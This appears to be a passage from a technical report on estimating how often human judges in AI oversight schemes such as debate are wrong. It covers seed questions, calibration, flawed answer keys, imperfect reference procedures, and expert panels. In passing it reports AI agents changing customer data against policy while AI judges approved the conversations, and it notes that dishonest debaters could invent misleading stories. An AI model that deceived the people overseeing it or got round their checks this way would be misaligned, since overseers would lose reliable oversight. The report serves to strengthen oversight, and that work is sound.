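The paper's own main experiment used subjects that participants were less likely to know already. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got the model's suggestions about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, so neither group did better than someone who accepted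 every GPT-4 answer.

An experimenter can detect this problem by having judges answer each seed question before they see any AI output. If most of their later success is on questions they had already answered correctly, the test provides little evidence about how they would do on questions that nobody can answer without help.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A judge can also reject a wrong answer because she mistakes a harmless sentence for an error, and miss the real mistake. Her verdict counts as correct, but she may accept a later answer that contains the same mistake without that sentence.

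*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five groups of worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors. A judge says whether a solution is correct or flawed, then names the error. The first score in the table is F1, which differs from accuracy. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and falls when the judge accepts flawed solutions or rejects correct ones. The second score is the share of flawed solutions for which the human experts named the right error.

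| Material | F1 for the verdict | Named the right error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard medical exam questions (one clinician) | 0.55 | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 60% |
| US law, sentence by sentence | 0.91 | 59% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence (one expert) | 0.92 | 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence (majority of three clinicians) | 0.94 | 85% |

The legal and Lojban experts did about equally well on the verdict, but the legal experts named the error far less often. A test that recorded only verdicts would not have shown this difference. The experts did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons, naming the flaw only 26% of the time.

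The second score probably understates what the experts noticed. An AI model decided whether each description matched the answer key, so an expert who found a different but real flaw would get no credit. *FindTheFlaws* also notes that the programmers often disagreed with one another, so some items may be ambiguous. An experimenter who wants to know whether a low error rate will last would do best to examine the cases in which the judge rejected a wrong answer but gave a reason that doesn't hold up.

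### Cooke's classical model

Seed questions can also determine how much weight to give each judge's answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this, the classical model. In it, experts estimate quantities, such as the yearly failure rate of a valve. An expert gives three values for each quantity. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the truth will fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

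Cooke scores each expert on calibration and on information. To get the calibration score, the analyst counts how often the truth fell into each interval over n seed questions, turns the counts into shares sᵢ, and compares them with the expected shares pᵢ:

I = Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The result is zero if the shares match exactly. For an expert whose probabilities are right, 2n·I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score rises as the expert's intervals get narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

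An example with three experts and 20 seed questions shows how this works without a cut-off.

| Expert | Times the truth fell in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | under 0.1% |

Expert C gets almost no weight because the true answer fell outside her 5% to 95% range on half of the questions, even though she sounds the most precise. The analyst uses the experts' weights to average their probability distributions for the quantities nobody knows.

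The weights are bound to perform well on the questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, therefore left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the omitted question. In 2008 he reported that they had no reliable advantage over weighting all the experts equally. Cooke replied that this test is biased against the weights, because leaving out a question that an expert did badly on raises her weight when the weights are tested on that question.

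Later analysts set aside larger groups of seed questions and repeated the test with many different splits. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in most of them. The advantage was smaller than on the questions used to set the weights. Both sides of this dispute tested the weights on other seed questions, so neither result shows that the experts who do best on seed questions also do best on the quantities nobody knows.

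Someone who supervises AI systems could weight a panel of judges in a similar way. The weighted panel is then a new human oracle and needs its own test on fresh seed questions.

### Stated confidence as a second estimate

Judges' confidence gives a second way to estimate their error rate, and it has the advantage that they can state it on unanswered questions too. The experimenter sorts the seed questions into bands by stated confidence and measures the error rate e_b in each band b. On the unanswered questions, she needs only the share w_b that falls in each band. The estimate is

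e ≈ Σ w_b · e_b

When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of questions remained and the error rate was 6%. Since the overall error rate was 12%, judges must have been wrong on about 23% of the other 35%. If the same judges were that confident on only 40% of a new set of questions, their expected error rate would be 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 23%, or about 16%.

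The experimenter measures how often judges are right at each level of confidence, so judges don't need to describe their own accuracy correctly. But a given level of confidence must correspond to the same accuracy on the questions with known answers as on those without. Judges were right more often than they claimed in the debates about hidden stories, but less often than they claimed in the COVID-19 debates, especially when they were more than 80% confident. Calibrating judges on the stories and applying the result to the COVID-19 debates would therefore have underestimated how often they were wrong.

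Rahman and colleagues also report Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a judge gave an answer and the truth (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so the probabilities they gave after hearing an adviser were less accurate than always saying 50%.

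Confidence may also be a poor guide to accuracy on unanswered questions. In the *Confirmation Bias* experiment, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues found that confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so it still gave some indication of whether an answer was right. But when nobody knows the answer, judges will often find nothing to contradict a wrong one, and this may make them more confident in it.

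An experimenter can check whether a calibration carries over to new topics by calibrating confidence on all but one of the seed topics and predicting the error rate on the topic left out. If the predictions fail on known topics, she has no good reason to trust them on unknown ones. The calibration also depends on how judges are paid. The judges in Wen and colleagues' programming task earned more by claiming certainty, so a calibration based on their confidence would be of little use for judges paid differently.

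### When the answer key is wrong

Experts sometimes put wrong answers in the answer key. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard problems, written and vetted by professional mathematicians to test AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026. The correction followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Some of these errors may be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, but a judge marked against the old version could have lost points for being right.

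In *FindTheFlaws*, experts similarly checked whether samples were clear and ready to use. They accepted 382 of 396 samples based on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists, but only 222 of 319 based on medical exam questions. The medical questions had been chosen to be hard for AI models, and choosing questions this way tends to gather bad ones.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a judge errs on 3% of all questions, independently of the key. The experimenter will mark about 49 of the judge's answers wrong, but in about 19 of those cases the judge is right and the key is wrong. If the experimenter keeps only the questions marked wrong, the key will be wrong on nearly 40% of them.

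An experimenter who knows roughly how good the key is can allow for its mistakes. If the measured error rate is m and the key is wrong on a share a of the questions, then the judge's real error rate satisfies

e ≤ m + a

because a real mistake can pass unnoticed only where the key is wrong too. With a key that is wrong 1% of the time, even a judge who agrees with it on every question can't prove an error rate below 1%.

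If the answer key may contain mistakes, the experimenter should recheck every question that the judge apparently got wrong and a random sample of those on which judge and key agree. Rechecking only the apparent errors corrects the key's mistakes that raised the judge's measured error rate but leaves those that lowered it. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions and the experimenter marks 60 answers wrong, but rechecking shows that the judge was right on 40 of them. The measured error rate falls from 6% to 2%. If a random sample of 100 of the other 940 answers then contains one mistake that the judge and the key share, there are probably about nine such mistakes in total, and the better estimate of the error rate is 2.9%.

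### From known answers to unknown ones

Even if the answer key has no errors, the experimenter has measured the judge only on questions that somebody can answer. The k-fold bound doesn't help, because a question without a known answer cannot appear in the test.

The best evidence that judging skill carries over comes from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to predict world events. A small group did much better than the rest and, as Irving and Askell point out, stayed accurate over several years without falling back to the average. Nobody knew the answers when the volunteers made their predictions, so this group's skill did extend to questions that were open at the time. However, events would soon settle those questions, and the subjects were similar each year.

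Experiments on debate are less encouraging. The error rate after a debate was 12% for questions about hidden stories, 30% for claims about COVID-19 and 42% for Carro and colleagues' questions about little-known technologies. The judges, debaters and formats also differed, so the subject may not explain all of the variation. Still, a developer who used the first figure to estimate the third would have been too low by a factor of more than three, even though all three sets of questions had known answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well in such tests may do well only where the right answers are available.

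Answerable questions are also likely to be the easier ones, because the method that lets people answer a question often helps the judge too. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current AI models, solved two (3%) of the 68 open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom collected. That figure measures an AI system's ability to find proofs, not a human's ability to judge them. But an experimenter who made seed questions out of the solved conjectures would have only two, and they would probably be among the easiest of the 68.

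Experimenters add to this effect when they filter their questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This gave them a reliable answer key, but Lehner warns against this kind of selection. Khan and colleagues also expect debate to need some verifiable evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

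Hiding information can have the opposite effect. The judges in that experiment had never seen the story. Annotators who could read it were right 89% of the time on questions of this difficulty, even before the strictest filtering. A judge with full access to the relevant information may therefore do better on some unanswered questions than on artificial seed questions. An experimenter can't assume that the test errs on the safe side without further evidence.

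One partial check is to sort the seed questions by how long specialists needed to settle them. If the judge's error rate is 2% for questions that took an hour, 5% for those that took a day and 12% for those that took a month, assuming 2% for questions that are still open would be reckless. If the error rate stays flat, there is a stronger case that it also applies to open questions, although those may still be of a different kind.

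The experimenter can also work out how much transfer the safety argument needs. Suppose that specialists could settle a share g of the questions that reach the judge, and that seed questions represent this share well. If the judge's error rate is e₁ on these and e₂ on the rest, the overall rate is g·e₁ + (1 − g)·e₂. To keep it below the error bound ε, she needs

e₂ ≤ (ε − g·e₁) / (1 − g)

With a bound of 5% and a measured e₁ of 2%, the judge's error rate on unanswerable questions can be as high as 12% if they make up 30% of the total, but only 5.75% if they make up 80%. So the safety argument holds at 30% even if judges are six times as likely to err on unanswerable questions, but at 80% it fails if they are three times as likely. The COVID-19 and hidden-story experiments already differ by nearly that much, a factor of two and a half.

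## Comparing judges with a better-resourced procedure

Unanswered questions can't serve as seed questions, but a reference procedure, such as a team of specialists or a judge given a week instead of ten minutes, can still produce answers to them. Irving suggested comparing these answers with an ordinary judge's.

The comparison measures how often the judge and the better-resourced procedure disagree. To calculate the judge's error rate from this, the experimenter also needs to know how often the procedure is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same question.

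### Running the comparison

The experimenter draws a random sample from the questions that reach the judge. The judge and the reference procedure both answer every sampled question, and neither sees the other's answers. The disagreement rate d is the share of sampled questions on which their answers differ.

A reference team that sees the judge's answers may shift its own towards them, which lowers d and makes the judge look better. Makers of medical tests face a similar problem when they have no perfect test to compare a new one with. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2003) rules out any reference procedure that uses the new test's own result.

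If the judge reads a debate, the experimenter also has to decide what the reference team reads. If the team gets only the transcript, it may fall for the same misleading argument as the judge. It has a better chance of noticing that the argument is misleading if it also gets the underlying documents.

The mix of questions affects d even if neither side's skill changes. In a worked example from the FDA, a new test and an older one disagree on 4.1% of 220 patients. With four times as many healthy patients, they would disagree on only 2.5%, because they rarely differ on healthy people. This is another reason to match the mix of true and false claims to the judge's real work.

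### From disagreement to error

On a yes-or-no question, two answers differ exactly when one of them is wrong. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the questions, the reference on a share r, and both on a share s, then the judge alone is wrong on e − s and the reference alone on r − s. So

d = (e − s) + (r − s) = e + r − 2s

and therefore

e = d − r + 2s

Suppose the judge and the reference disagree on 12% of questions, and the reference is wrong on 4%. The judge's error rate then depends on how often both are wrong on the same question.

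| Overlap of errors | Shared error s | Judge's error rate e |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0% | 8% |
| Independent errors | 0.35% | 8.7% |
| Judge shares every reference error | 4% | 16% |

If the errors are independent, then s = e·r, which gives e = (d − r)/(1 − 2r). The estimate of e rises with the overlap, s, because shared errors are counted as agreement. The experimenter can see that the answers differ on 12% of questions, but can't tell which of the matching answers on the other 88% are wrong.

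Since s can't be negative or larger than either error rate, e must satisfy

|d − r| ≤ e ≤ d + r

These limits also hold for questions with more than two possible answers, but the exact formula does not, because two wrong answers may then differ.

To show that e is at most ε, the experimenter needs d + r ≤ ε. If the safety argument depends on an error bound of 5% and the reference errs on 4% of questions, the judge can disagree with the reference on at most 1%. If the reference errs on 6%, even perfect agreement cannot establish the 5% bound.

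### How much errors overlap

Medical statisticians have developed several corrections for an imperfect reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) lists seven that apply when the reference's accuracy is known. One of the seven gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single estimate. Other corrections assume that the test being evaluated and the reference err independently, which Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) call "a highly questionable assumption in most cases" in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*.

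Errors can overlap even when the judge and the reference have no bias in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 10% of questions are hard. The judge errs on 50% of these and the reference on 30%, while on easy questions they err on 2% and 1%. Within each group, their errors are independent. The judge's overall error rate (e) is then 6.8%, the reference's (r) is 3.9%, and their disagreement rate (d) is 7.7%. An experimenter who knew r and d exactly but assumed independence across all questions would estimate e at 4.1%.

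When an answer key is available, studies of AI judges can measure how often two judges make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, an AI judge that returns a verdict in about 0.15 seconds without explaining it, with GPT-6 Astra, which reasons first and costs 277 times as much. On 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, JEV chose the wrong answer 75 times and GPT-6 Astra 24 times. Both were wrong on 15 pairs, about three times the 5 expected if their errors were independent.

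*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled requests from customers of an airline or a shop. An AI judge read each conversation and decided whether the agent had done its job. A scoring program compared the final state of the customer database with an answer key. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and their labels can be used to estimate error rates for both the judge and the program.

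In the table, "judge" means the procedure being tested and "reference" means the procedure it is compared with. The last column is the estimate of e calculated from d and r by assuming independence.

| Comparison | e | r | s | d | e if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's worked example | 3.6% | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | below zero |
| Li, Miao and colleagues, JudgeBench | 21.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
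| Im, AI judge and scoring program | 41.6% | 18.2% | about 8% | 43.8% | 40.3% |

In the FDA's example, the older test is wrong about 15 patients but the two tests disagree about only nine, so both must be wrong about at least six of the same patients. An experimenter can tell from a negative estimate that the assumption is false, but the JudgeBench estimate of 14.9% looks reasonable even though it is too low by almost a third.

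Assuming independence works well in Im's case, perhaps because the judge reads the conversation while the program checks the database. A reference that relies on different evidence from the judge's is less likely to make the same mistakes. The figure for s is approximate because it combines the disagreement rate for all 2,160 conversations with error rates estimated from 120.

Two procedures can also be wrong much more often than they disagree. Li, Miao and colleagues found 2,332 items on which JEV reported complete confidence. GPT-6 and JEV differed on two of them, less than 0.1%, but each was wrong on 2.2% according to the answer keys. An experimenter who took the disagreement rate as the error rate would have underestimated it by a factor of about 25, although some of these apparent errors are mistakes in the keys, and human judges may share fewer errors than AI models do.

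### If the reference is only assumed to be no worse

Often the experimenter can't put a number on r but is willing to assume that the reference errs no more often than the judge. Disagreements happen only where one of them is wrong, so d ≤ e + r ≤ 2e, and therefore

e ≥ d/2

Suppose a judge and a better-resourced procedure disagree on 12% of questions. If the procedure is wrong no more often than the judge, the judge is wrong on at least 6% of all questions. A safety argument that assumes the judge is wrong on at most 5% then fails, even if we don't know which answer was right in each disagreement.

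Sampling error weakens this a little. If the 12% comes from 36 disagreements in 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate starts at about 8.8%, so the experimenter can claim only that e is at least 4.4%. With 120 disagreements in 1,000 questions, the lower limit on e is about 5.1%, just enough to reject the 5% bound.

The assumption provides no upper limit. The judge and the reference might both be wrong whenever they agree, which would make the judge's error rate at least 94%. The lower limit can also be far below the real rate. Im asked the same AI judge twice about each conversation, and its two verdicts differed 1.8% of the time. Treating one run as the reference for the other gives a lower limit of 0.9%, but the judge was wrong in about 42% of conversations.

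The assumption that r ≤ e can also fail, as in the FDA's example, where the established test makes almost twice as many errors as the new one. Experimenters can check the assumption by having a third party settle the disagreements. When Li, Miao and colleagues did this for the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which their AI judges differed, a human sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. On the other 11, the human could not pick one answer as better. Such cases count towards d but may not be errors by either judge, so the experimenter should report them separately before relying on the d/2 limit.

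### A ladder of costlier procedures

An experimenter can avoid trusting a single reference by using a series of procedures, each with more resources than the last. An ordinary judge might spend ten minutes on a question, a specialist a day, a team a week, and a larger team several months. The experimenter then measures how often each procedure disagrees with the next.

If the ordinary judge and the top procedure give different answers to a question, some pair of neighbours on the ladder must differ on it as well. The judge's disagreement with the top is therefore at most the sum of the disagreements along the way:

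d(bottom, top) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …

If the disagreement rates are 12%, 6% and 3%, and would keep halving if the ladder continued forever, they sum to 24%, so the judge differs from the ladder's limit on at most 24% of questions. If each rate were instead a quarter of the one before, the sum would be 16%. In that case the judge would also differ from the limit on at least 8% of questions, because the later steps could reverse at most 4 points of the initial 12%.

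In the halving example, the experimenter has measured only 21 of the 24 points. The other three depend on the pattern continuing through procedures nobody has run, and it could break if a larger team gained access to a new instrument or data set. Small samples add uncertainty. The top procedures may be so expensive that the experimenter can apply them to only 100 questions, and three disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7.6%.

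If the experimenter has the judge's and the top procedure's answers to the same questions, comparing them directly usually gives a tighter figure than summing the disagreements at each step. On a yes-or-no question, an answer that changes twice between the judge and the top procedure ends where it began, so the sum counts two disagreements while the direct comparison counts none.

Even a perfectly measured ladder shows only how far the judge is from the ladder's limit. If the limit is wrong on a share r∞ of questions, the judge's error rate e is at most 24% + r∞, and the disagreement rates contain no information about r∞. For example, a ladder of physicists in 1880 would have converged on the mistaken view that light travels through an aether, with hardly any disagreement at the top.

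A judge can keep making the same error even after it is given more resources. The annotators in Im's study confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent changed customer data against company policy. The AI judge approved all 11. It approved them all again when it was given the policy document, and again when it was also given untruncated transcripts. Its verdicts on these 11 cases therefore agreed completely across the three steps, although all of them were wrong. A stronger model approved six of the 11 without the policy document and none with it, but with the document it also rejected most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

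### The problem with checking only disagreements

Because the best procedure takes a lot of resources, evaluators may use it only where the judge and the reference disagree, and assume both are right where they agree. Diagnostic testers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It systematically misses errors that the judge and the reference share, because nobody checks the cases where they agree.

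In the FDA's example, the new test is wrong about eight of 220 patients. It disagrees with the older test about nine patients, and a perfect third test shows that the new test is right about eight of those nine. If the analysts correct only the nine disputed results, the new test appears to be wrong about one patient in 220, or 0.5%. Its real error rate is 3.6%, because the two tests agree on seven of the eight patients it gets wrong.

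The correction can only increase apparent agreement, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling disputes by coin toss would make the new test look better. Hawkins and colleagues add that the corrected figure isn't always further from the truth than the original. An uncorrected comparison counts the reference's mistakes as errors by the new test, and either bias may be larger.

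The practice has been hard to eliminate. McAdam (2001) wrote that it was disappointing to learn how often laboratories used it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 disputed results and then reported improved agreement on positive samples, although 34 remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles disputed results better, by reporting an investigation of them without using it to recalculate the test's performance.

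Checking disagreements reveals the difference between the two error rates, because shared errors add equally to both. In the FDA's example, the new test alone is wrong about one patient and the older test alone about eight, so the older test made seven more mistakes in total. An experimenter who knows r from another source can then work out e. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* used a similar method to compare an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor. The researchers supplemented the disputed cases with other model inputs and had to check only 307 of 4,302 episodes. They estimated that the new model correctly cleared 87.5% of the episodes without the condition, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation.

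### Auditing the agreements

Without a known r, the repair is the same as for a faulty answer key: the better procedure also has to examine a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the judge and the reference disagree on 120 of 1,000 questions, and adjudicators decide that the judge was wrong on 90 of these and the reference on 30. The adjudicators then examine 300 of the 880 agreements and find six shared errors, or 2%. The judge's error rate is

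e ≈ 9% + 0.88 × 2% ≈ 10.8%

and the reference's is about 4.8%. Checking only the disagreements would have given 9% and 3%. Six errors in 300 are also compatible with a shared-error rate of up to about 3.9% among the agreements, which would put e at 12.4%.

An audit can still save a lot of work. In an invented example with 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues tested 200 from each of the four combinations of positive and negative results. Those 800 tests were as precise as about 1,450 direct comparisons would have been for estimating how many diseased specimens the new test catches. An audit saves less when the experimenter needs to rule out rare shared errors. The experimenter would have to audit about 600 agreements and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of agreements are wrong. The FDA warns that checking everything may sometimes be simpler.

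Recent studies of AI judges follow this advice only in part. From a set of 990 items, Li, Miao and colleagues had people check every item that JEV or GPT-6 got wrong according to the answer key, including those on which the two judges agreed. Both judges contradicted the key on 26 items from HaluEval, which tests whether an answer fits the evidence supplied with it. The human checkers decided that the judges were right and the key was wrong on 24 of these, and an audit of only the judges' disagreements would have missed all 24.

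Both judges agreed with the key on the other 827 items, and the checkers examined only 20 of these. They overturned none and could not decide on two. Even if those 20 had been a simple random sample, up to about 14% of the 827 could still be wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues say their audit was not random.

Im sampled conversations on which the evaluators agreed as well as those on which they differed, and weighted each group by its real share. Including the agreements matters because the judge, the scoring program and a simple rule all approved more than half of the conversations. But the two annotators then discussed only the 62 of 120 conversations on which they disagreed, so any mistake that both made in the other 58 went into the final labels. An experimenter who audits the judge thoroughly can therefore still reintroduce discrepant analysis, in which only disagreements are rechecked, when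 preparing the human reference.

Audits of agreements can miss errors that the adjudicators share. If the judge, the reference team and the adjudicators all fail to check a medical study for subgroup searches, the audit will confirm the mistake. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to establish whether auditing agreements removes enough of the bias when the adjudication is itself imperfect.

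### Finding the reference's own error rate

To estimate the judges' error rate, e, the experimenter needs to know r, the error rate of the better-resourced procedure. But r can't be measured directly either, because nobody knows the right answers to the questions. A third procedure would help only if its error rate were known, and measuring that rate raises the same problem.

Guessing r can produce almost any result. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, analysed readings of brain-wave recordings from emergency patients. The specialists who made the reference readings had the patient's medical information and the technician's notes, while the specialists being tested read the same recordings without either. If the reference readings were perfect, the tested specialists correctly cleared 64% of normal recordings. If the reference readings caught only 90% of abnormal recordings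 and correctly cleared 98% of normal ones, the same data put that figure at 81%. The calculation also assumes that the two sets of readings err independently given the patient's true condition, which is doubtful if a recording shows no trace of an abnormality that the patient has.

Some kinds of evidence can show that r is at least a certain level, but not that it is low. If two separately recruited teams follow the same reference procedure and disagree on 6% of questions, their average error rate is at least 3%. Similarly, each time adjudicators correctly settle a dispute in the ordinary judge's favour, they identify a reference error.

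For an upper limit, the experimenter needs some questions with known answers. She can mix these seed questions into the reference team's work without identifying them. If the team answers all 300 seed questions correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the team is equally reliable on the open questions and d is 12%, the judge's error rate is between 11% and 13%. She can also check the team's answers to open questions that people later settle, although these are probably the easier ones.

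The FDA accepts a correction based on a reference procedure's known error rate only in the rare cases where earlier studies have established that rate against a perfect standard on similar patients. No such standard exists for open questions. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) adds that these corrections need a detailed account of the reference procedure, including its cut-offs and how many people it excluded. A reference team should therefore record which questions it declined to answer and what rule it used when its members disagreed.

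If the evidence about the reference's error rate, r, remains weak, the experimenter can report how large r could be before the safety argument fails. Suppose the judge may err on at most 5% of questions and disagrees with the reference on 2%. The judge is then sure to meet the bound as long as the reference errs on no more than 3%. Reviewers can consider whether such a team would plausibly answer at least 97% of these questions correctly.

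## Using an expert team as the reference

A team of specialists is the obvious reference for hard questions, but its error rate depends on how the experimenter sets it up. Medical researchers have long used such teams. No single test settles whether a patient has dementia or heart failure, so researchers evaluating a new test for such a condition often ask a panel of doctors to study each patient's records and decide on a diagnosis. They then score the new test against the panel's diagnoses.

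Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 of these studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Only 14 gave complete information about who was on the panel, what its members saw and how they reached a decision. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2024) reviewed 318 later studies in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* and found that 21% still left the decision method unclear or unreported. Without those details, nobody can rerun the panel or judge how far to trust it.

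### Choosing the members

Bertens and colleagues advise researchers to consider whether the panel covers every field relevant to the diagnosis. Of the 61 studies that reported their panel members' fields, 37 had panels with more than one field, and the most varied panel had six. Ideally, the same people should judge every case. If that isn't possible, one member or one field of expertise can be present throughout, which keeps the panel's standards fairly consistent. Many of the studies called their panel members experts without giving their profession or years of experience.

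Including experts from several fields is just as important in AI oversight. Three cardiologists who review a heart-drug trial may all miss the subgroup trap, but a statistician would probably notice it. The experimenter should also avoid recruiting the whole team from the judge's school or workplace, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

### More experts or better evidence

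Most medical panels are small. Of the 63 studies in the 2013 review that reported panel size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three. In the later review, 29% of studies had at most two experts per patient, 55% had three or four, and 16% had five or more. Bertens and colleagues thought three or fewer seemed low, because researchers convene a panel when the diagnosis is difficult.

A simulation suggests that adding more experts to a panel may not help much. In *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025) simulated patients with and without a disease, each with results from four imperfect tests. Simulated experts used those results to estimate the probability of disease, and the panel's combined probability became a yes-or-no diagnosis. The researchers then used these diagnoses to estimate how often a new test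 caught the disease, when the true figure was 80%.

When each of the four tests was right 80% of the time, the estimates ranged from 60.1% to 77.4%, depending on the other settings. When each was right 70% of the time, they ranged from 48.5% to 73.4%. The average squared error of the estimates was the same with two, three or ten experts, and it was no lower with 1,000 patients than with 100.

The evidence limits how accurate even perfect experts can be. Suppose half of the patients have the disease, the four tests err independently, and an expert interprets the results perfectly. She will still be wrong whenever three or four tests are wrong, and half of the time when two are. Ten such experts reading the same four results would do no better. The last column of the table applies the formula for an imperfect reference to a judge whose true error rate is 20% and whose errors are independent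 of the panel's.

| Accuracy of each of the four tests | Lowest possible error rate for the panel | Judge's apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.6% | 33.0% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 21.7% |

Real specialists also misread files and overlook results, and a second or third reader can correct such slips. The simulated experts made few such mistakes, because each started from the probability that the evidence justified and departed from it only somewhat. The simulation therefore probably underestimates how much three experts improve on one. But once slips are rare, an experimenter will usually gain more from giving the team the raw data or time to rerun an analysis than from adding a fourth expert to read the same summary.

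The new test usually looked less accurate than it was, because its errors were independent of those in the panel's evidence. When a human judge makes the same mistakes as the team, the judge's error rate looks lower than it is.

### What the team sees

In 79 of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the panel worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also gave the panel original results such as scans. Summaries save time, but a mistake in one reaches every panel member, which is another reason to give a reference team the underlying documents.

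About a quarter of the studies also showed their panel what happened to the patient afterwards, which can make a diagnosis more credible. But some patients never return, and those who do may have had different tests, so the panel knows more about some patients than others. An experimenter who uses later replications to settle questions about published research would have the same problem, because other scientists choose which results to replicate.

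A team that knows the judge's answer may be more likely to agree with it, which medical researchers call incorporation bias. Of the 53 studies that reported what their panels could see, 21 showed them everything. Another 23 withheld the result of the test under evaluation, and nine withheld some other result.

Withholding a new test's result from the panel can make its diagnosis less accurate, because the result may be a good clue. Two studies dealt with this by asking the panel for a diagnosis first without the result and then with it. The same procedure would suit a human judge. Suppose the team disagrees with the judge on 30 of 300 questions, then reads his reasons and adopts his answer on 12 of them. The disagreement rate is 10% using the team's first answers and 6% using its revised ones, and only the first figure is free of the judge's influence. Someone else has to examine the 12 changes,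 because the judge may have noticed something the team missed or persuaded it to abandon a correct answer.

### Independent votes

The team's members may vote separately or decide together. According to Kellerhuis and colleagues, 33% of the 318 studies collected independent judgments and 27% had the team discuss every case. In 11%, the team discussed only the cases its members disagreed on, and in 8% an additional expert settled those cases.

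The classic argument for independent votes is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an odd number n of judges, each of whom is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the panel grows, and if p is below one half, it falls towards 0. For three judges the formula reduces to 3p² − 2p³, so three specialists who are each right 80% of the time have a majority that is right 89.6% of the time.

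Members are independent here if one member's mistake on a question does not make another's more likely. Specialists who learned from the same textbook or rely on the same data set don't meet this condition. Suppose the three specialists take their answer from a common source on 30% of questions, and that source is also right 80% of the time. Their majority is then wrong on 13.3% of questions instead of 10.4%. With 25 such specialists, the majority is wrong on 6.0% instead of less than 0.1%, and adding more specialists cannot bring the error rate below 6%.

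Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 non-experts and found that reading an AI debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. To study voting, they formed 72 hypothetical groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by stated confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. With a plain majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so after the debate, weighting increased the number of correct groups by only two out of 72.

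Most of that increase came from the debate, and voting added little. In the experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual verdicts after the debate were right. The jury theorem predicts that majorities of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%.

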